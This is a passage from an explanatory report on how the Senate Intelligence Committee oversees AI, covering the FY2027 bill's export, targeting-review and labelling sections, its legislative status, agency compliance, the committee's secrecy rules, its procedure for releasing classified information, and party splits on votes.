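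Each assessment would cover the recipient country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and its likely use of the technology. It would also include a judgement on whether the export would strengthen American dominance in AI, which could count in favour of a sale. The committee argues that the section is needed because a bad export decision is hard to reverse, and because it knows of no formal way to get such an assessment to the president and Congress in time.

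That is a good reason to examine large sales, but the section has no minimum size. A licence for a few chips would need the same assessment as one for an enormous data center, and three months' notice would delay both. The committees would gain time to object but could not veto a licence. The legal duty falls on the DNI, but Commerce grants the licences, so it would have to tell the DNI well in advance which ones it meant to approve. The section doesn't expressly forbid Commerce to grant a licence if the assessment is late.

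### The targeting provisions

Sections 702 and 706 came from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the committee. He secured five amendments, according to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. Four of them correspond to five AI sections: the two on targeting, the one on novel uses and the two on research. The fifth, on people who get access to secrets without the usual clearance, appears as a direction in the committee's report, not in the bill.

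At the markup on 20 May, the committee started from a draft by Cotton and Warner, adopted 22 amendments together by voice vote, and then approved the bill. The committee did not list the amendments in its report, but Kelly's were almost certainly among them, since it adopted no others.

Section 702 would require the DNI to review the policies on using AI to produce intelligence for lethal strikes within 60 days, and the workflows within 90 days. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint assessments, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors. The DNI would then report which tools the agencies use and for which tasks, how much autonomy the tools have, and whether a person must check their output before an agency passes it on. The report would also explain how users learn about a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends.

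The section would not require a human check and would leave any change in policy to the DNI's judgment. The committees would learn how the system is supposed to work, but they might not learn how often it fails, because the section doesn't call for a count of past errors or of strikes involving AI.

Section 706 would have a more direct effect on daily work. For example, a model at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, might identify a truck as a missile launcher, and an analyst might send the finding on for a possible strike. The file would need a label showing that AI made the identification, which model it was, what task the model performed and whom to contact with questions.

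Kelly's office describes the label as visible to all users, including military personnel, but the bill guarantees this only on the intelligence community's own systems. If an officer copied the truck's location into a military targeting system outside the community, the section would not require the label to go with it. The labelling policy would be due within 60 days, a month before the DNI had to finish reviewing the workflows the policy is meant to cover.

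The DNI would send the targeting report to the Senate and House intelligence committees. The armed services committees, which oversee the forces that carry out strikes, are not among the recipients, although some senators serve on both the intelligence and armed services committees. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but the section doesn't require anyone to publish it. Elsewhere in its report, the committee told the DNI to publish the unclassified part of a study of foreign scam centers. Without a similar instruction, the public would see the targeting report only if the DNI or the committees chose to release it.

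The bill's requirements will take effect only if the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. If the bill became law on 18 December 2026, a year after the last one did, the labelling policy would be due on 16 February 2027 and the report on 16 June.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent S. 4615 to the full Senate on 20 May, which placed it on its calendar the same day. There is no public sign of a Senate vote since then. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version on 20 July, according to Vance (2026), *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The House bill would greatly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. It would also expand the security center and create a chief AI officer to coordinate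 strategy, although the 2026 act already assigns tasks to an officer with that title. Vance doesn't mention a targeting review or labels, so Kelly's provisions may depend on the Senate's negotiators.

The most likely route to enactment is again the annual defense bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In early December, the committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page had documents from the House stages but no compromise with the Senate, so it is still unclear whether the final defense bill will include the intelligence act, or which AI sections would survive. If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends on 3 January 2027, S. 4615 will lapse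 and the Senate Intelligence Committee will have to start again under a Democratic chairman.

### Have the agencies complied?

There appears to be no public evidence that the agencies have carried out the AI requirements already in law. The committee did not assess their compliance in its August 2026 report. The DNI's first standards for removing DeepSeek were due on 16 February 2026, and a list of AI systems that several agencies could reuse is due on 18 December. The NSA's guidance on theft has no deadline, and the NSA may issue it in classified form, so the agencies may have done the work without the public knowing.

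The 2027 bill's definition of a novel use relies on the AI inventories that agencies keep under the 2023 act, so the drafters presumably believe that those inventories exist, though this doesn't show that they are complete.

The agencies have ignored at least one mandate on another subject. The 2025 act required the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. About a year later, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart wrote that the group did not exist and that the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". The committees gave the two officials another 30 days. The agencies could also ignore the AI sections of the 2027 bill, because those sections set no penalty for a late or missing report.

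## How do secrecy and bipartisanship shape the committee's AI work?

Even if the agencies deliver every report on AI that Congress asks for, most will go to a committee that works behind closed doors, so the public has to trust 17 senators and their staff to read them critically. Strict secrecy rules are supposed to make the agencies confident enough to speak openly to the committee. The almost even split between the parties is supposed to stop either one from hiding an embarrassing secret without the other knowing, though the minority may not have the votes to reveal it.

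### Who can see the committee's secrets

Under the committee's rules, its meetings are open unless a Senate-wide exception applies. National security is one of those exceptions, and it covers most of what the committee does. A Capitol Police officer guards the entrance to its offices. Classified papers go back into a secure room every night, and a registry lists each one.

Senators have access to secrets because of their office. According to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, staff need a security clearance, which the committee grants after consulting the DNI, and they must promise under oath to follow the secrecy rules even after they leave. Even with a clearance, staff may see only what they need for their work.

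Members can discuss most secrets with cleared officials, the House intelligence committee and other senators who need the information for official business. The classified annex has tighter limits. Under the rules printed in the Congressional Record, a senator outside the intelligence and Appropriations committees needs approval from both the chairman and the vice chairman, or from their staff directors, to see it. If a member of Armed Services got approval to check the annex's funding for an AI targeting tool, the committee would record the senator's name, and the senator could not mention the figure at a public hearing.

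An outside AI expert would face the same approval process and also need a clearance and an official reason to see the material. The committee can hire cleared consultants, but its rules require it to rely on full-time employees as far as practical.

### Eighteen closed briefings and two open hearings

The Senate Intelligence Committee's published list shows 20 hearings and meetings between 4 November 2025 and 18 March 2026, of which 18 were closed. The closed ones are all titled "Intelligence Matters", so the list doesn't show whether any of them dealt with AI. The two open hearings were on Joshua Rudd's nomination to run the NSA and on worldwide threats.

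The annual threat hearing, held on 18 March, accompanies a public assessment by the intelligence community. The 2026 assessment gave AI far more space than the previous two, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It named China as the most capable competitor in AI, warned of the dangers of autonomous weapons, and stated that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts. Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, told the committee that attackers had used an AI tool in an August 2025 data-extortion operation against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions.

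Defense One also noted that neither the 2026 hearing nor the assessment dealt meaningfully with AI in election interference and propaganda, which officials had discussed at length at the equivalent hearing in 2024. The threat hadn't gone away, so the change probably reflects the administration's priorities. Senators can ask about such gaps at a public hearing, but Democrats had more urgent questions about the war with Iran, and Gabbard repeatedly deflected them, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026).

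These accounts don't cover how well the American agencies' own AI works. The committee may well have asked about that in some of its 18 closed briefings.

### What secrecy allows and what it costs

In a closed session, an NSA official can tell senators which foreign laboratory has stolen an American model and how the agency found out, or admit that one of the agency's own models keeps making a particular mistake. Without secrecy, the committee would probably hear neither, because disclosing the theft publicly would warn the thieves and disclosing the mistake would show an adversary what to exploit.

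Some of what the Senate Intelligence Committee learns reaches the public, but without the evidence. In its report on the 2027 bill, the committee wrote that foreign adversaries had used or illicitly acquired American AI for influence campaigns, hacking, weapons design and surveillance. It gave no cases or numbers, so readers can't tell whether the problem is widespread or whether the committee has a few alarming examples in mind.

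The agencies can also keep secrets from most of the committee. In his dissent on the 2026 bill, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and the panel's longest-serving member, wrote that the agencies were withholding information from everyone else by limiting briefings to the "Gang of 8", the party leaders in both houses and the heads of the two intelligence committees. He wrote that they were also restricting staff access to programs, and he called both abuses the worst in 20 years, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on that bill. He gave no examples, and outsiders can't check the claim. If he is right, the limits on staff access would be particularly damaging to oversight of AI, because a senator with a few minutes for a technical briefing depends heavily on staff who have studied the program.

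Secrecy also limits the outside expertise available to the committee. An independent researcher who could spot a flawed test of a model will normally never see the test. The committee recognizes part of the problem, and argued in its 2027 report that giving leading AI companies and researchers faster clearances or one-time access to secrets would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter foreign threats. That would help companies defend themselves, but it wouldn't necessarily bring the committee independent advice about the agencies' own systems.

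### How the Senate can overrule the president

Secrecy isn't entirely the president's decision. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400 sets out how the Senate can publish classified information even if the president objects:

1. Any member of the committee can ask for a vote on releasing a piece of information, and the committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If the committee votes for release but the executive branch wants to keep the information secret, the committee informs and consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
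3. The president has five days to object. The president must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the danger outweighs any public interest in disclosure. Without such an objection, the committee can publish.
4. If the president objects, the two party leaders together, or a majority of the committee, can take the question to the full Senate.
5. The Senate discusses the matter in closed session, then votes in public without revealing what the information is. It can order the release, forbid it or leave the final decision to the committee.

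If an agency's AI tool wrongly flagged thousands of Americans as foreign agents and the agency classified the number, a single senator on the committee could force a vote on publishing it. Democrats would currently need at least one Republican vote to win, as they would for a subpoena. From January 2027, a united Democratic majority could win in both the committee and the full Senate.

The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the procedure had never been used in nearly 40 years. The legal blog Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) found that the full Senate had apparently never voted on a release, perhaps partly because the steps are so elaborate.

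The steps also suited the executive branch. In a draft memo written nine days after the Senate passed the resolution, the CIA (1976) called section 8 "as good as the Executive branch could have hoped for". It thought the section might rarely be used, since the two sides had nearly always settled earlier disputes, often by deleting or changing a few words, but it warned that the section could become a lasting source of conflict. The CIA also quoted President Ford's view that neither a committee nor a single house of Congress could overrule the executive on secrecy. It listed the option of refusing to give the committee information unless the committee promised in advance not to disclose it. If the committee used section 8 today, it might face the same response and could lose later briefings on AI as a result.

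The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but the Senate can still punish a senator who skips the procedure. Its ethics committee investigates leaks and can recommend censure, removal from the Intelligence Committee or expulsion from the Senate.

On 30 April 2026, Cotton hinted at punishing Wyden during a debate on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. (This is unrelated to section 702 of the 2027 bill, which covers targeting.) It lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which also sweeps in messages from Americans. Wyden wanted the government to release a secret court opinion that, he said, had found serious violations. Cotton accused him of distorting classified material and warned of "consequences", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026).

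Wyden got part of what he wanted without using section 8. He withheld his consent to a quick extension of the power until Cotton and Warner agreed to ask the DNI and the attorney general to release the opinion within 15 days. He also said that AI was "driving so much" of the debate and that "new tools require new rules", according to the floor record reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Amending the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2026). He didn't elaborate, but the connection is fairly clear. A model can search far more intercepted messages than analysts could read, so limits designed for human searches may no longer protect people as well.

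### The votes on the 2026 and 2027 bills

The committee's leaders describe its annual bill as bipartisan, and the final votes support that description, but the votes on individual amendments are more divided.

| Date | Question | Vote | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Wyden's amendment to the classified annex | 5 to 12 | Five Democrats against everyone else |
| July 2025 | Send the 2026 bill to the Senate | 15 to 2 | Wyden and Heinrich opposed |
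| May 2026 | Wyden's amendment on whistleblowers | 8 to 9 | Party line |
| May 2026 | Wyden's amendment on contractors that sell location data | 8 to 9 | Party line |
| May 2026 | Cotton's motion to end Wyden's appeal over two annex amendments | 9 to 8 | Party line |
| May 2026 | Send the 2027 bill to the Senate | 14 to 3 | Wyden, Heinrich and Ossoff opposed |

The party-line votes of 2026 followed similar ones in 2025, when the committee split 9 to 8 over Cotton's proposal to bar certain foreign nationals from national laboratories and rejected two other Wyden amendments by 8 to 9.

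AI has been an exception so far. In 2025 the committee adopted five AI amendments by Warner, on subjects from high-impact systems to publicly available models, and its report records no roll call on any of them. The amendments it adopted in 2026 also passed without a roll call. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, praised the bill's measures to keep AI technology from spreading to adversaries and said he had championed them.

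Most of the known AI amendments came from Democrats. In the leaders' joint press release on the 2027 bill, which Cotton's office published, Warner discussed AI oversight, while Cotton discussed Chinese products and foreign intelligence collection and didn't mention AI. Cotton seems to accept AI provisions that matter more to the Democrats, perhaps in return for his own priorities. The need for agreement may also explain why many of the provisions require reports and few forbid anything, though the committee publishes no record of the bargaining that could confirm this.

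### The amendments the committee refused to consider

The most serious dispute over the 2027 bill concerned activities the public knows nothing about. Wyden filed two amendments to the classified annex because, he wrote, he had deep concerns about certain intelligence activities. Cotton ruled that the amendments had missed the committee's deadline. Wyden appealed, and the nine Republicans voted to set the appeal aside, so the committee never voted on the amendments.

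Wyden objected that he had submitted his amendments to the annex five days before the markup. In more than 25 years on the committee, he wrote, he couldn't recall it ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex, regardless of when a member submitted it. He also wrote that the majority hadn't even let him discuss the activities. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, joined him in a shorter dissent, which objected to both the activities and the process. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, the third senator to vote against the bill, added no explanation to the report.

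The Republicans seem to have given no public reply beyond the missed deadline. Five of them, including Cotton, added their own views to the report, but these covered domestic intelligence work under President Biden and intelligence sharing with Israel. The joint press release doesn't mention the dispute either.

A deadline for amendments is reasonable, since staff need time to work out what a change to a secret program would cost or disrupt, and members shouldn't have to vote on something they have barely read. Wyden doesn't say that he met the deadline. But the committee's published rules don't contain one, so the majority was presumably enforcing a deadline set for this markup, and could have waived it for a colleague who had given five days' notice.

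The refusal looks worse because the committee had voted on a Wyden amendment to the annex in 2025. Three members of the Democratic caucus, Bennet, Angus King and Mark Kelly, helped defeat that amendment. In 2026 all three sided with Wyden on the appeal but still voted for the bill. They seem to have thought the committee should consider his amendments, whether or not they supported them.

The printed dissents contain no criticism of the AI title. The disputed activities may or may not involve AI. According to his office, Senator Heinrich had already expressed "deep concerns" about matters in the annex, or missing from it, when he voted against the 2026 bill, but he couldn't publicly say what they were.

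Some of the issues Wyden has publicly raised could affect AI indirectly. In *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), a statement from his office, he complained that the 2027 bill would end Senate confirmation for four posts. Two are the general counsels of the CIA and the DNI's office, whose lawyers would advise on whether a new use of AI was legal. Another is the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which the committee wants to help brief AI companies on foreign spying. Senators would lose the chance to question these nominees in public about AI. Wyden's defeated amendment on whistleblowers might also have helped an employee warn the committee about a dangerous AI system.

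### The impasse of June 2026

The strain became public when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, to temporarily lead the intelligence community. As concern about Pulte grew, the Senate blocked an extension of Section 702 on 5 June in a 47–52 vote, with some Republicans joining the Democrats (Cappelletti, 2026, *Senate blocks extending key surveillance program following backlash over Trump pick*). Trump then nominated Clayton as the permanent DNI, but the surveillance power lapsed on 12 June.

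For a few days a deal seemed possible. Warner said he hoped the Senate would confirm Clayton that week, according to CBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says he hopes Senate can confirm Trump's DNI pick* (2026). The committee scheduled a hearing for 17 June. Early that morning Trump put the nomination on hold until the Senate approved his choice for a prosecutor's job in New York, and tied the surveillance power to a separate bill on voter identification. Roll Call's *An empty committee room defines Senate-White House relations* (2026) described spectators waiting for a witness whom Trump had told not to come.

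Republicans were frustrated too. Thom Tillis, who isn't on the committee, said that Clayton had probably been about to win some Democratic support. The committee finally approved him in July by 9 votes to 8, which matches its party split. The delay may not have caused that result, but it can't have helped Clayton win Democratic votes.

The impasse wasn't about AI, but the committee's AI work depends heavily on the DNI, who would have to carry out much of the AI title in the 2027 bill. An acting DNI could do this without having answered the committee's questions at a confirmation hearing.

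### Does the design work?

Secrecy makes it hard for people who have seen the committee's work to judge it in public. The committee's rules forbid staff to discuss the substance of its secret work with outsiders, even after they leave, unless the committee or the Senate allows it. Former employees can discuss the committee in general terms, but they can't describe how well it questioned an agency about a secret AI program. The judgements that reach the public often come from senators, agencies and outside critics, who all have their own interests or lack the full record.

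Much of the disagreement is about why the committee hasn't used section 8. Critics quoted by the Anchorage Daily News said this showed that Congress was unwilling to question the agencies' claims that information had to stay secret. A second article on the legal blog Point of Order, *SSCI’s Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate’s Prerogatives* (2014), criticized the committee for not using section 8 to release its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program, arguing that it was giving up a power the Senate had deliberately created.

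The more favourable reading is that the threat of disclosure leads agencies to compromise in private. An agency that knows the committee could go to the full Senate has a reason to offer a compromise, and the same article argued that section 8 seems designed to produce that result. The CIA's 1976 memo only partly supports this reading. Negotiation had settled nearly all earlier disputes, but the CIA thought much would depend on whether the new committee confronted the executive branch or cooperated with it.

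The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records is strong evidence for the critics. Some members of the committee knew about it and wanted to warn the public, but said that secrecy rules prevented them. In 2013 Wyden tried to get James Clapper, then the DNI, to acknowledge it at a hearing. Months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to the public by leaking documents about it. The committee had been informed, as intended, but that didn't lead to a public debate. The same could happen with a secret AI program, since it would fall under the same disclosure rules.

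Defenders can point to the bills the committee has kept producing with large majorities during a bitter period in American politics, and to its members' agreement on fairly detailed demands about AI. This record shows that members can write rules together, but not how hard they press the agencies about the answers. The CIA saw another possible benefit in 1976, when it wrote that a well-informed committee could become "a powerful defender" of the agencies. A committee might defend an AI program because it had examined it carefully or because it had grown too close to the people running it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

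Historians may eventually be able to read the records of the committee's briefings on AI. The Church Committee's archived records became eligible for public release in October 2026, about fifty years after its inquiry, and the intelligence committee has told the CIA to make declassifying them a priority, with the help of AI tools. If the AI briefing records take as long, they will come out in the 2070s.
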